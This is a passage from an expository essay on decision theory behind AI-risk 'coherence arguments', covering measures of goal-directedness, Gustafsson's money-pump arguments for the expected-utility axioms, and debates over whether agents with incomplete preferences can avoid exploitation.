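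### What a whole policy reveals

A system's policy covers what it would have done in other situations, as well as what it did in a single history. We could raise the price of the banana to 50p, offer the carrot first, or unplug the twitching robot and see whether it resists. Such tests rule out many utility functions and are worth running. But they can't test the claim that a system maximizes some utility function, because the point-per-action construction fits the whole policy too. They may also fail to identify the system's goal.

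Suppose that Ana must choose between a red box and a blue box. One contains chocolate and the other liquorice. She takes the red box, and two accounts of her fit:

- She thinks there is an 80% chance that the chocolate is in the red box, and she values chocolate at 1 and liquorice at 0.
- She thinks there is a 20% chance that the chocolate is in the red box, and she values chocolate at 0 and liquorice at 1.

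The expected utility of the red box is

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.8 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 0.2 \times 0 + 0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$$

and the blue box comes to 0.2 on both accounts. Ana will therefore make the same choices between the boxes, and between any gambles over them, whichever account is true. We could separate the accounts by letting her see inside, or by offering her a plain choice between the two sweets. Savage's theorem can arrive at a single probability function because it assumes that we know her preferences in cases like these as well.

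Even if we open the boxes, we can't infer what Ana wants from her choice if she may be bad at getting it. Say she sees both sweets and takes the chocolate. She may want chocolate and choose well, or want liquorice and choose as badly as possible. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies this ambiguity for an observer who already knows a person's entire policy $\pi$. It represents all the person's rationality and bias as a planner $p$, which turns a reward function $R$ into a policy. A planner and a reward function fit the person if $p(R) = \pi$. Every reward function fits when paired with some planner, such as one that ignores the reward and always outputs $\pi$, so the policy alone doesn't rule out any reward function.

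Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists often do, won't identify the right planner $p$ and reward function $R$. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that generates it. Applying $p$ to $R$ gives the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. Some absurd pairs come close to this minimum. In one, the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, as in Shah's construction. For any sensible pair, there is also another of about the same complexity that reverses both the person's goals and the way she pursues them.

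These results assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could give any chosen pair a short description. The further claim that sensible pairs are more complex than absurd ones rests on informal argument. For instance, a sensible account of a shopper has to specify how much the last digits of her social security number affect what she will pay for chocolate, and why they have less effect on what she will pay for wine. Because people often agree about one another's goals, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that they share assumptions about likely goals and normal reasoning that they can't have learned from behaviour alone.

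### When is the description worth having?

Fernandez accepts that Shah's argument is sound, but thinks it misses a connection between utility maximization and goal-directedness. On his account, a system is goal-directed if modelling it as a utility maximizer is the best way to predict it. "Best" may mean quickest for the observer. You could predict a chess program's moves by working through its code on paper, but it would usually be quicker to ask which move you would make if you wanted to win. "Best" may also mean using the shortest program that makes the prediction. A program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the robot perfectly. A program that models the whole world and then finds the action that maximizes the robot's peculiar utility function would be much longer and no more accurate.

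Shah replied that meeting this standard doesn't show that a system is dangerous. Many of his relatives understand a laptop best by imagining that it has goals, but they needn't worry about it taking over the world. He also thought the proposal fitted his aim of starting arguments about AI risk from goal-directedness instead of utility maximization. Another participant objected that, in practice, we would have to work out much of a system's behaviour before we could tell whether the maximizer model predicts it best, and by then we may be able to answer our original question directly.

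Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already turned a similar idea into a calculation. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that we can explain some things best by their mechanism and others by their beliefs and desires. A "device" in their sense maps inputs to outputs, and an "agent" pursues a goal, possibly with mistakes. If the two are equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives

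$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{actions}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

where $M_g$ is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the agents under consideration, and $M_d$ is the same average for devices. They tested this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices chose each move from the previous move and whatever was directly ahead. The agents headed for one of the balloons.

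| Behaviour of the triangle | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | device | over 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | agent | 900 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | agent | nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | device | 12 to 1 |

The method handles clumsy pursuit of a goal well. It classifies circling as the work of a device, but that is because the four balloons were the only goals on the list. If the list had included running in that particular circle, an agent could have explained the circling too. In another trial, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another. The agent description won easily when the calculation allowed agents to switch goals, and the device description won when it didn't. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge this dependence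 on assumptions by calling their definition relative and the resulting probability subjective.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Later work asks how goal-directed a system is. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a system by how much better we can predict its actions if we assume that it is pursuing a given utility function, at whatever level of competence fits best, than if we guess at random. Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best cheese-seeking model also gives that move a probability of 0.8. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's moves, minus the same figure for a coin flip:

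$$(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) - \ln 0.5 \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$$

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure reflects how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident, whether the mouse is seeking the cheese or avoiding it. Changing the unit or zero point of the utility function does not change the scores.

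When nobody knows the utility function, MacDermott and colleagues search a chosen class of them for the best predictor. They prove that a policy gets the maximum score whenever it is the only optimal policy for the utility function being tested. Any policy without random choices, including the twitching robot's, therefore gets the maximum if the class includes the function that awards a point for each action that policy prescribes. The score is informative only if the researcher excludes such functions.

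Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, measure goal-directedness without naming a goal. They ask how much more likely a policy is to arise from picking a reward function at random and nearly maximizing it than from picking a policy at random. Their strictest version uses sparse reward functions, which reward only a few states, so that doing well requires looking ahead. Shah's construction doesn't undermine this version, because a reward for every action is far from sparse. For language models they had to use a looser proxy. They trained copies of Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, on maths problems, giving some copies feedback on one word fragment per text and others feedback on every fragment. A classifier could tell the two groups apart from their internal activity, even on a second set of problems. This is evidence that sparse feedback leaves a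 recognizable trace, but it falls far short of showing that the models have a goal.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticizes that last step and the wider hope of measuring goal-directedness objectively. Behavioural scores depend on first defining goals and agents formally, and methods that look inside a system depend on what its internal states mean. The paper concludes that such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system.

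Looking inside a system may still help with ambiguities like Ana's. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes, which are tools for decoding information from a model's internal activity. Researchers use the probes to look for the agent's beliefs about its surroundings and its plans several steps ahead, so that they can judge its actions against what it appears to believe. With Ana, this would mean finding out where she thinks the chocolate is before inferring which sweets she prefers. Inferring what she wants from her beliefs and actions would still require an assumption about how well she chooses.

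## How does a money pump work, and what must it assume?

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that together leave it with a sure loss. The exploitability premise of the coherence argument requires one for every axiom. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) offers the most complete set, with pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to a pump for continuity.

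### Twenty dollars at a time

The book opens with an example set in a dean's office in 1955. The university has offered a candidate a full professorship at $5,000 a year, but it could also employ her as an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. She prefers the full professorship to the associate one, and the associate one to the assistant one, because each step up in prestige is worth $500 to her. But she prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because $1,000 is too much to give up.

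The dean knows this, so he lets her pay $20 to exchange the full professorship for the assistant one, $20 to exchange that for the associate one, and $20 to exchange that for the full one. She now has the job she started with and $60 less, and the dean can offer her the same trades again.

The scheme works only if she will pay for what she prefers, because the dean could get no money from someone who preferred one job to another but wouldn't pay a cent to get it. Gustafsson assumes that whenever she strictly prefers one option to another, she would still prefer it after paying some small amount for it.

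### An agent that sees the offers coming

A candidate who knew about all three offers could protect herself by backward induction, which means predicting her last choice first and using that prediction to make the earlier ones. At the third offer she would pay to get the full professorship back, so accepting the second would leave her with the full professorship and $60 less. She would rather be an assistant professor who has paid $20, so she would refuse the second offer. She would therefore pay only once, accepting the first offer because she prefers the assistant professorship to her current job even after paying $20.

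The classic pump thus catches only an agent who ignores the offers still to come. Losing money to someone who knows more than you do needn't show that anything is wrong with your preferences, so a convincing pump has to work on an agent who knows the whole scheme in advance. In the pump from *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), the exploiter repeats an offer if the agent refuses it, making at most three offers in total. This works only if the agent trusts herself to choose rationally even after making an irrational choice, which she might reasonably doubt.

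Gustafsson relies instead on a pump that he published with the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz in 2020. Applied to the candidate, it begins with the dean announcing that she can pay him $20 to keep the full professorship and hear no more offers. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate professorship in exchange, at no charge. If she refuses that too, he will offer her the assistant professorship, also at no charge. She works backward from the last offer:

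| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | assistant professorship | full professorship | accept |
| Second | associate professorship | assistant professorship, through the third offer | accept |
| First | full professorship, less $20 | associate professorship, through the second offer | accept |

So her foresight now leads her to pay $20 for a job that she could have kept for free by refusing three times. Accepting any offer ends the scheme, so the argument doesn't have to assume that she would trust herself after a mistake. A longer series of such offers could raise the loss above $1,000,000, as long as each small payment leaves her preferences between the jobs unchanged.

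One objection is that she never had the option of keeping the job for free, since she can't make her later self refuse. Gustafsson agrees that paying is reasonable given her preferences. He criticizes the preferences themselves, because the only reason she can't count on refusing later is that they are cyclic.

### Transitivity without a circle

In *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, Mongin (2012) points out that the classic pump does not fully defend transitivity, because preferences can violate it without forming a circle of strict preferences. Suppose the candidate still prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, but is now indifferent between assistant and full. She need not accept the dean's third offer, so his scheme stops there.

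Gustafsson restarts the pump by taking $20 off the full professorship. The agent still prefers this version to the associate professorship. She should also prefer the assistant professorship to it, since she liked the assistant professorship exactly as much as the full professorship without the deduction. Her strict preferences among the three options now form a cycle, so the pump works.

The word "should" in that argument relies on a small piece of transitivity, which is the axiom in question. Gustafsson therefore gives a second argument, using three gambles that depend on which of three events occurs:

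| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | full | associate | assistant |
| Second | associate | assistant | full |
| Third | assistant | full | associate |

Whatever happens, the first gamble gives her a job she likes at least as much as the one from the second, and in events 1 and 2 she likes it more. The second gamble beats the third in the same way, and the third beats the first. If she prefers a gamble that is never worse and sometimes better, her strict preferences among the three form a circle, and the dean can use these gambles in the money pump.

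### A pump against violations of independence

*Money-Pump Arguments* gives the example of someone who prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. She also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because she may get nothing either way and $3 million is the better prize. The second pair is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into each option. Under Independence, this mixing shouldn't reverse her preference.

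Suppose that she holds a ticket with two stages. She rolls a die, and on a 1 or a 2 she gets nothing. On any other number, she flips a coin for $3 million. Her ticket is therefore worth a one-in-three chance of $3 million. An exploiter tells her in advance that he will make up to two offers:

1. Before the roll, she may pay him $100 to leave her alone with her ticket.
2. If she refuses and the die shows 3 or more, he will offer her $1 million in place of the coin flip.

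At the second offer she would take the million, since she prefers it to the coin flip. Refusing the first offer therefore gives her a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Paying gives her a one-in-three chance of $3 million, less $100. She prefers the bigger prize by enough to cover the fee, so she pays. Each column below has a probability of one third:

| Plan | Die shows 1 or 2 | Die shows 3–6, coin loses | Die shows 3–6, coin wins |
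|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $100 | −$100 | −$100 | $2,999,900 |
| Refuse both offers | $0 | $0 | $3,000,000 |
| Refuse, then take the million | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

She may still become a millionaire, but in every column she ends up $100 worse off than if she had refused both offers, because she paid for a ticket she already owned.

Allais's pattern needs a different pump, because people who show it may have no preference between the options that the mixing starts from. In his example, they prefer lottery C, a certain $1 million, to D, and prefer B to A. Suppose a coin flip will give such a person either D or A. After the flip, she would pay $2 to swap D for C, or A for B. But a coin flip between C and B has the same overall odds as one between D and A, namely a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. Before the flip, then, she can see that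 the swaps will cost her $2 without improving her odds, and she would pay $1 to rule them out, even though she could have kept the original coin flip for free. The pump assumes that she prefers the smaller fee when the odds of every prize are the same. The philosopher Lara Buchak, who defends Allais's pattern, accepts an even stronger principle.

### Why continuity has only a weaker argument

Someone prefers two candy bars to one, and either to sudden death. She wouldn't accept any chance of death, however small, to get the second bar, so her preferences violate continuity. If she had a gamble that would almost certainly yield two bars but carried a slight risk of death, she would pay a penny to have the two bars for certain. This is because she prefers two bars less a penny to one bar, and one bar to any gamble that might kill her. She would pay the same penny whether the risk was one in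 ten or one in a trillion.

She gets something she cares about for her penny, so this isn't a sure loss. To call her irrational, Gustafsson has to assume that no rational agent would pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in the odds. He admits that this may be less plausible than assuming that no rational agent would pay for what it could keep for free. Some agents violate continuity, satisfy the other three axioms, and can't be led into a sure loss by any series of trades. One example is an agent that always picks the option with the smallest chance of the worst outcome, and looks at the next-worst outcome only to break a tie.

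It is also doubtful that an advanced AI would avoid paying such pennies. Suppose engineers build a system to promote wellbeing, and it treats suffering as worse in proportion to the number of people who suffer. It would then treat an outcome in which infinitely many people suffer as infinitely bad, and would accept a fixed loss to reduce the probability of that outcome by any amount, however small. Gustafsson finds this behaviour fanatical, though he grants that infinite differences in value may justify it.

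Others could not easily exploit the trait either. A stranger who demands £100 to prevent infinite suffering may be lying, and the system may have a better way to spend the £100 on preventing it. Some designers may even want a system with this trait. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) calls for utilities that can differ by more than any finite factor, which would violate continuity.

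The exploitability premise therefore fails for this axiom. This does only limited damage to the coherence argument, because an agent that satisfies the other three axioms over a finite set of outcomes still acts as if it had a ranked list of utility functions. It maximizes the expected value of the first and uses each later one only to break ties.

### What the pumps assume

The remaining pumps work only under certain conditions:

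- The agent's preferences stay fixed throughout. The dean gets nothing from a candidate who comes to like the full professorship best.
- The agent trades whenever it prefers the result, and is willing to pay something for it.
- It knows the whole series of offers and correctly predicts its own later choices.
- The description of an outcome leaves out irrelevant history. If "an associate professorship after refusing to pay the dean" counts as a separate outcome, the candidate's preferences may contain no circle. Gustafsson, in the spirit of Broome's answer to Maurice, separates two outcomes only if rationality doesn't require indifference between them.
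- The agent takes each choice afresh, considering only what it can still get. Plans it has made and options it has already refused carry no weight. Gustafsson calls this assumption decision-tree separability.

The last assumption is the most disputed. According to the opening post of the forum discussion *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, it amounts to giving agents no memory. That is slightly too strong, since the candidate may remember everything the dean has said, as long as she doesn't treat it as a reason. But the post is right that an agent with circular preferences could look over the whole scheme, choose an outcome in which it isn't pumped, and refuse any trade that leads elsewhere.

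One participant replied that non-circular preferences are much more useful for describing a system that is trying to achieve things in the world. Another answered that a system trying to bring about a particular history is also trying to achieve things in the world, and that we can learn much less about such a system from money pumps.

### Making a plan and keeping to it

Resolute choice means adopting a plan and following it even where you would choose differently without it. A resolute candidate decides at the start to refuse every offer. When the dean offers her the assistant professorship, she prefers it to her full professorship, but she refuses, so she keeps the full professorship and pays nothing.

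If she follows the plan by acting against her own preference, Gustafsson considers her irrational, because her preference between the two jobs is supposed to reflect everything she cares about. If she changes her preferences when she adopts the plan, she avoids the money pump only by giving up her cyclic preferences, which he counts as a victory for money-pump arguments.

She might also bind herself in advance so that she can't accept. Gustafsson replies that this adds an option the original scheme didn't contain. If binding herself costs more than $20, she would do better to pay the dean. Finally, she might value keeping to her plans, or never falling for a money pump, for its own sake. Gustafsson thinks this is like caring about a sunk cost. By the third offer, the dean is no longer asking for money, and having once made a plan is no reason to turn down a job she prefers.

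*Money Pump with Foresight* accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but argues that rationality applies to actions one at a time and so doesn't require resoluteness. *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006) reports that the philosopher Isaac Levi rejected every money-pump argument that depends on a sequence of choices, along with similar arguments about bets and beliefs.

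### A norm of rationality is not a prediction

Gustafsson concludes that preferences which violate the axioms are irrational. A single possible pump is enough for him, because he thinks that whether you are rational shouldn't depend on which offers you happen to receive. He says that he doesn't assume money pumps are likely to occur, and that he isn't trying to show that circular preferences have bad effects.

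The coherence argument needs a different conclusion, that advanced AI systems will not have such preferences. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that writers on AI safety have used the same pumps to support this prediction. The prediction depends heavily on whether anyone would run the pump. Whether a system has a good reason to stick to its plan matters much less, since a candidate who refuses out of stubbornness still keeps her $20.

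Most of Gustafsson's replies to resolute choice therefore give little support to the prediction, because they imply that the resolute candidate is irrational but not that she loses money. The exception is his reply about changing preferences, because a system that escapes a pump by giving up its circular preferences has become more coherent. He notes experimental evidence that people don't let anyone pump them continuously, and suggests that those who revise their preferences have learned the lesson. The same evidence would also fit people who keep their circular preferences and stop trading.

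The resolute candidate, for example, acts in the dean's office as if she likes the full professorship best. If another university offers her a plain choice between a full and an assistant professorship the next day, she will take the assistant one. Her choices across separate occasions still form a cycle, but nobody has made money from it. Her policy does have a drawback by her own standards, since she turned down a job that she preferred at the time. Training or self-modification might act on that drawback, but only evidence about those processes can show whether they would remove the cycle or preserve her resolute policy.

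### Could a pump become a theorem?

The money pump argument could be stated as a theorem if we included every assumption. An agent with strictly circular preferences will pay the dean if it keeps those preferences fixed, foresees his offers, makes each choice afresh and would rather pay $20 than accept the associate professorship. The table of three offers proves this, but it doesn't show whether any real system meets these conditions.

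A theorem of this kind would still not establish the general claim that Thornley rejected. *Let's look for coherence theorems* restates that claim more precisely, as the claim that only expected utility maximizers can play a game without choosing a dominated strategy. The paper sets out to prove that this is false in general.

The standard is also too strict for expected utility maximizers in some infinite cases. Suppose someone offers you a little more money at every step, forever, but takes it all back and charges a fee if you never stop. Wherever you stop, stopping one step later would have been better, so every plan is dominated, even if your preferences are coherent. Gustafsson therefore treats paying for what you could have kept for free as a sign of irrationality, but not missing a sure gain.

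### How the pumps depend on completeness

Gustafsson's argument for transitivity assumes completeness, the one for independence assumes completeness and transitivity, and the one for continuity assumes the other three axioms. Some of the pumps work without assuming completeness, including those against circles of preference (even circles with some indifference), the holder of the two-stage ticket, and Allais's pattern. But these pumps cover only part of what the axioms require.

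Suppose the candidate prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, but can't compare assistant with full. She violates transitivity, but the repair that worked for indifference may fail. Taking $20 off the full professorship may still leave her unable to compare it with the assistant one, in which case her strict preferences don't form a cycle. To exploit her, the exploiter would first need a money pump that works against incomplete preferences.

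## Can an agent with incomplete preferences avoid exploitation?

The candidate who can't compare a full professorship with an assistant one has incomplete preferences. No utility function can represent them, because any two numbers can be compared. If she can protect herself from sure losses, the exploitability premise is false for completeness, and most of Gustafsson's case for the other axioms loses its support too.

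### The dollar test

An agent with no strict preference between two options may be indifferent between them, or it may have a preferential gap, meaning that it likes neither option at least as much as the other. Completeness allows indifference but rules out preferential gaps. *There are no coherence theorems* illustrates indifference with two pots of ten dollar bills, where adding a dollar to either pot makes the agent prefer that pot. The agent may also have no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If adding a dollar to the egg doesn't create a preference, the agent has a preferential gap.

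Omohundro defended completeness by saying that an agent has to choose. An agent with a preference gap does choose, perhaps at random, but it takes a series of choices to reveal whether the agent was indifferent. Suppose it sometimes picks the egg over the album and sometimes the album over the egg, and its choices stay mixed when a dollar is added to the egg, yet it always picks the egg with the dollar over the egg alone. If mixed choices meant equal utility, the album would have the same utility as the egg and as the egg with the dollar, but those two can't have equal utility because the agent always picks the one with the dollar.

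### A pump that permits a loss without forcing it

In 1997, the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a two-step money pump against preferential gaps. The agent owns the egg, and someone offers to swap it for the album. If the agent accepts, the same person offers to return the egg if the agent hands back the album and pays a dollar. The agent has no preference against either swap, so it may accept both and end up with the egg it started with and one dollar less.

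The agent could also refuse either offer without going against any preference, unlike the candidate with circular preferences, who preferred to accept each of the dean's offers.

Gustafsson has a longer pump that does force the loss. He first argues that taking the egg minus a dollar at the last step can't be irrational, since the agent doesn't prefer the album and, by decision-tree separability, options it has already refused don't count. But making both swaps is irrational, and he holds that an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice. He concludes that the mistake must be the first swap, when the agent gives up the egg. The general rule is that an agent shouldn't give up an option for a choice between a worse version of it and something incomparable to it. He uses this rule to build a pump in which the agent has no acceptable way to avoid the loss.

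The argument works as a prediction about AI only if advanced systems' choices will satisfy separability. Thornley replies with a policy that violates separability.

### Remembering what you turned down

Under Thornley's policy, an agent never chooses an option if it has already turned down another that it strictly prefers. An agent that owns the egg may swap it for the album, but it then refuses to trade the album for the egg less a dollar, because it strictly prefers the egg it gave up. It ends up with the album, which it doesn't consider worse than the egg.

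A policy like this would be costly if it sometimes made the agent act against its preferences. Thornley proves that it never does, on three assumptions:

- The agent's strict preferences are transitive.
- It knows in advance which trades it will meet.
- It can predict its later choices and take them into account earlier.

Suppose the agent can take A now or move on to a choice between B and C. It will move on only if at least one of B and C is not strictly worse than A, since otherwise it would foresee a loss. If B is strictly worse than A, the policy requires the agent to take C. This would go against its preferences only if C were strictly worse than B. But then C would also be strictly worse than A, by transitivity, and the agent would never have moved on because both options would be worse than A. The proof extends to longer series of choices.

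The policy needs a small change to handle gambles. If you turn down £40 for a coin flip that pays £100 or nothing, and you lose, the policy forbids you to accept £39 afterwards. After a reader raised a similar case, Thornley restricted the policy to periods when the agent hasn't learned the outcome of any of its gambles.

The assumption about foresight is harder to defend. The candidate in the earlier example prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, but can't compare full with assistant. The dean lets her choose between the full and assistant posts, and she takes the assistant one. He then offers her the associate post for $20, and then the full post for another $20. She could have taken the full post at the start if she had seen the upgrades coming. Otherwise, she can either pay $40 for a job she could have had for free or refuse an upgrade she prefers. Thornley conceded that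 this money pump seems to work on an agent that doesn't know which trades are coming, and that he had become less sure it was fair to assume advanced AI would have that knowledge. He took this as a possible reason to expect transitive preferences, but it isn't a reason to expect complete ones, because an agent with transitive preferences can still be unable to compare some options.

### What the complete class theorem takes for granted

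Thornley argues more broadly that none of the theorems cited in this debate is a coherence theorem, which he defines as a theorem stating that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. The representation theorems don't mention dominated strategies, and Dutch book arguments constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky had pointed readers to for the real argument, comes closest to meeting his definition.

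That theorem is about policies for acting on observations when the state of the world is unknown. In a simple case with no observations, suppose carrying an umbrella scores 6 in any weather, while leaving it at home scores 10 in dry weather and 0 in rain. Carrying a leaky umbrella scores 5 in dry weather and 2 in rain, so carrying the sound one dominates it. Carrying the sound umbrella maximizes expected utility when the probability of rain is above 40%, and leaving it at home does when the probability is below 40%. More generally, according to the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every state a positive probability.

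The proof plots each policy as a point whose coordinates are its scores in the different states. It then finds a line, or a hyperplane if there are more than two states, that separates the available policies from everything that would dominate the chosen one. The slope of the line gives the probabilities. The proof needs these scores, but an agent with a gap between the egg and the album has no single score for either. So the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences and derives the agent's probabilities.

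Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that Thornley's definition was too narrow. He compared the title to claiming that there are no voting impossibility theorems because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem can fail. Others preferred a looser definition like Arbital's, which covers any penalty for any kind of inconsistency. Thornley answered that people may use the term "coherence theorem" as they like, but that if a definition allows such theorems to exist, they can't support the coherence argument's conclusion.

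The objection is a fair criticism of the title, but it doesn't weaken the argument, because we still need a reason to expect complete preferences. People can prove small coherence theorems. Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) presents one for a setting in which each action fully determines the next state and the agent's values concern only the state at some final time.

Habryka also doubted that anyone had meant the strong claim. A powerful AI could satisfy every axiom except in one situation that never arises, and the argument that it is dangerous would still hold. But an agent that follows Thornley's policy can have any number of gaps in its preferences, including in situations it faces every day.

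### Would the agent object to a swap?

Yudkowsky replied to Thornley that he could fill in an agent's missing preferences himself. Whenever the agent had no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a money pump, and he didn't expect the agent to object. But an agent following Thornley's policy refuses the swap that would complete the pump. It can refuse because having no preference between two goods permits either choice, so Yudkowsky's reply works only against agents that always accept such swaps.

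Later in the exchange he made the better point that passing up free money is also a dominated strategy, even if nobody takes money from the agent. The simplest way to avoid Chang's pump, trading only for something you strictly prefer, has this problem. Suppose the owner of the egg can swap it for the album, and then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. An owner who trades only for strict improvements refuses the album and so never gets the extra dollar.

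### Committees with vetoes

Wentworth had proposed that trading rule in *Why Subagents?* (2019). His example was a market of traders, each with a utility function, in which a trade happens only if nobody loses by it. He argued that nobody can exploit this market, even though it doesn't maximize any single utility function. He suggested treating every unexploitable system with incomplete preferences as a committee of such traders. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006) supports this picture by showing that dropping completeness from a standard set of axioms leaves a set of expected utility functions instead of a single one.

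Four years later Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, persuaded Wentworth to change his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) imagine sharing a pizza, with each able to veto any swap of toppings. Lorell values mushroom at 1, pepperoni at 2 and anchovy at 3. Wentworth values anchovy at 1, mushroom at 2 and pepperoni at 3. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either.

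To see the effect of the vetoes, suppose that on half of all evenings they have a mushroom pizza and can swap it for anchovy. On the other half they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. Their average utilities are:

| Swaps they accept | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Mushroom for anchovy only | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Anchovy for pepperoni only | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Both | 2.5 | 2.0 |

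Because each can veto a swap, they accept neither. Both do better under a contract in which John stops vetoing anchovy and David stops vetoing pepperoni. They then get anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni in place of mushroom.

If the two kinds of evening aren't equally common, John and David can randomize the contract. For example, if three evenings in four start with anchovy, John gives up his veto for certain and David gives up his with probability one third, which again leaves the expected share of anchovy unchanged. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with gaps like these has an incentive to complete its preferences, and that only utility maximizers have no such incentive. They offer the argument as a sketch for others to make rigorous.

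Thornley blamed the loss on the veto rule, under which the agent considers only the next trade. He proposed the Caprice Rule, under which an agent doesn't follow a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by every one of its utility functions and better by at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the remaining sequences. An agent that owns the egg and knows about both swaps will then make at least the first, so it may end up with the album or with the egg plus a dollar, but not with the egg alone. An owner that doesn't know about them won't notice that it missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences. According to Thornley, the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* therefore works only if someone far-sighted, such as a designer, sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent.

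Wentworth responded that real agents rarely know which trades are coming, even if they think ahead. Thornley proposed treating an uncertain series of trades as a lottery and applying the rule to that lottery.

If they do, accepting neither swap is ruled out, because the table shows that accepting both is better for David and for John. Deciding each swap by a coin flip is also ruled out, since it averages 2.25 for David and 1.75 for John. Each of the three plans left in the table would be chosen by some utility maximizer. Accepting both swaps maximizes the sum of the two utilities. Each of the other two plans maximizes a weighted average that gives either David or John more than two thirds of the weight.

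The geometric argument behind the complete class theorem also applies here, with committee members in place of states of the world and weights in place of probabilities. If the committee can randomize, any plan that can't be improved for one member without making another worse off maximizes some weighted average of the members' utilities. So Wentworth and Lorell are right about a single problem whose odds the committee knows, where it must act as if it had a single utility function to avoid ex ante losses. But the committee's preferences don't determine the weights, and it may use different ones in its next problem, so someone who knew all of its preferences still couldn't predict which plan it would follow.

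### Do past choices complete the preferences?

A related reply is that an agent following Thornley's policy may look from the outside as if its preferences were complete, because it remembers what it turned down and acts accordingly. Some commenters added that decision theory is only about outward behaviour.

Thornley partly accepted this. An agent that has taken the egg over the album must afterwards act as if it prefers the egg to the album minus a dollar, but it can still lack a preference between the egg and the album plus a dollar. After a wide enough variety of choices, it would have to act as if its preferences were complete, but this could take a very long time or never happen. He also denied that outward behaviour is enough, because we can't use the coherence argument to predict anything until we have said what the agent's preferences are about.

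Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, whether its preferences force the mistake or merely permit it. Under Petersen's proposed choice rule, the agent picks any currently acceptable plan that wasn't strictly worse, at an earlier stage, than another currently acceptable plan. The rule only selects among acceptable plans, so it never requires the agent to choose against a preference. Petersen proves that agents using this rule are invulnerable, under certainty and under uncertainty, provided that their preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference, though the preferences need not be transitive.

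This settles the narrow question for agents that know their decision problem, including the odds. Incomplete preferences don't condemn them to dominated strategies.

Whether the rule gradually completes the preferences is less settled. Petersen argues that it doesn't if the agent foresees all its options, and likens the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally have set off for the water. Wentworth objected that the completion then just happens at the start, when the agent somehow picks a plan, because from then on it behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Both descriptions are accurate, but they differ on what would happen if the mule faced the same choice again. That difference matters to someone testing many copies of a system, but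 much less to someone affected only by the plan that one copy has already chosen.

Some completion does occur when the agent meets options it didn't foresee. If an agent took the egg over the album and is then unexpectedly offered the album less a dollar, it has to keep the egg. Petersen proves a limit on this effect. If the options are sorted into classes so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but none in different classes, then however many choices it faces, it will still choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are classes.

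The limit doesn't cover the most familiar gaps in preference, though. Many people who can't choose between the egg and the album would take the egg plus a million dollars over the album. That option is comparable with both the egg and the album, so the options can't be sorted into such classes. The proof covers only gaps that no available improvement can close, and it doesn't cover problems that combine unforeseen options with chance events.

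### Support for completeness that doesn't depend on exploitation

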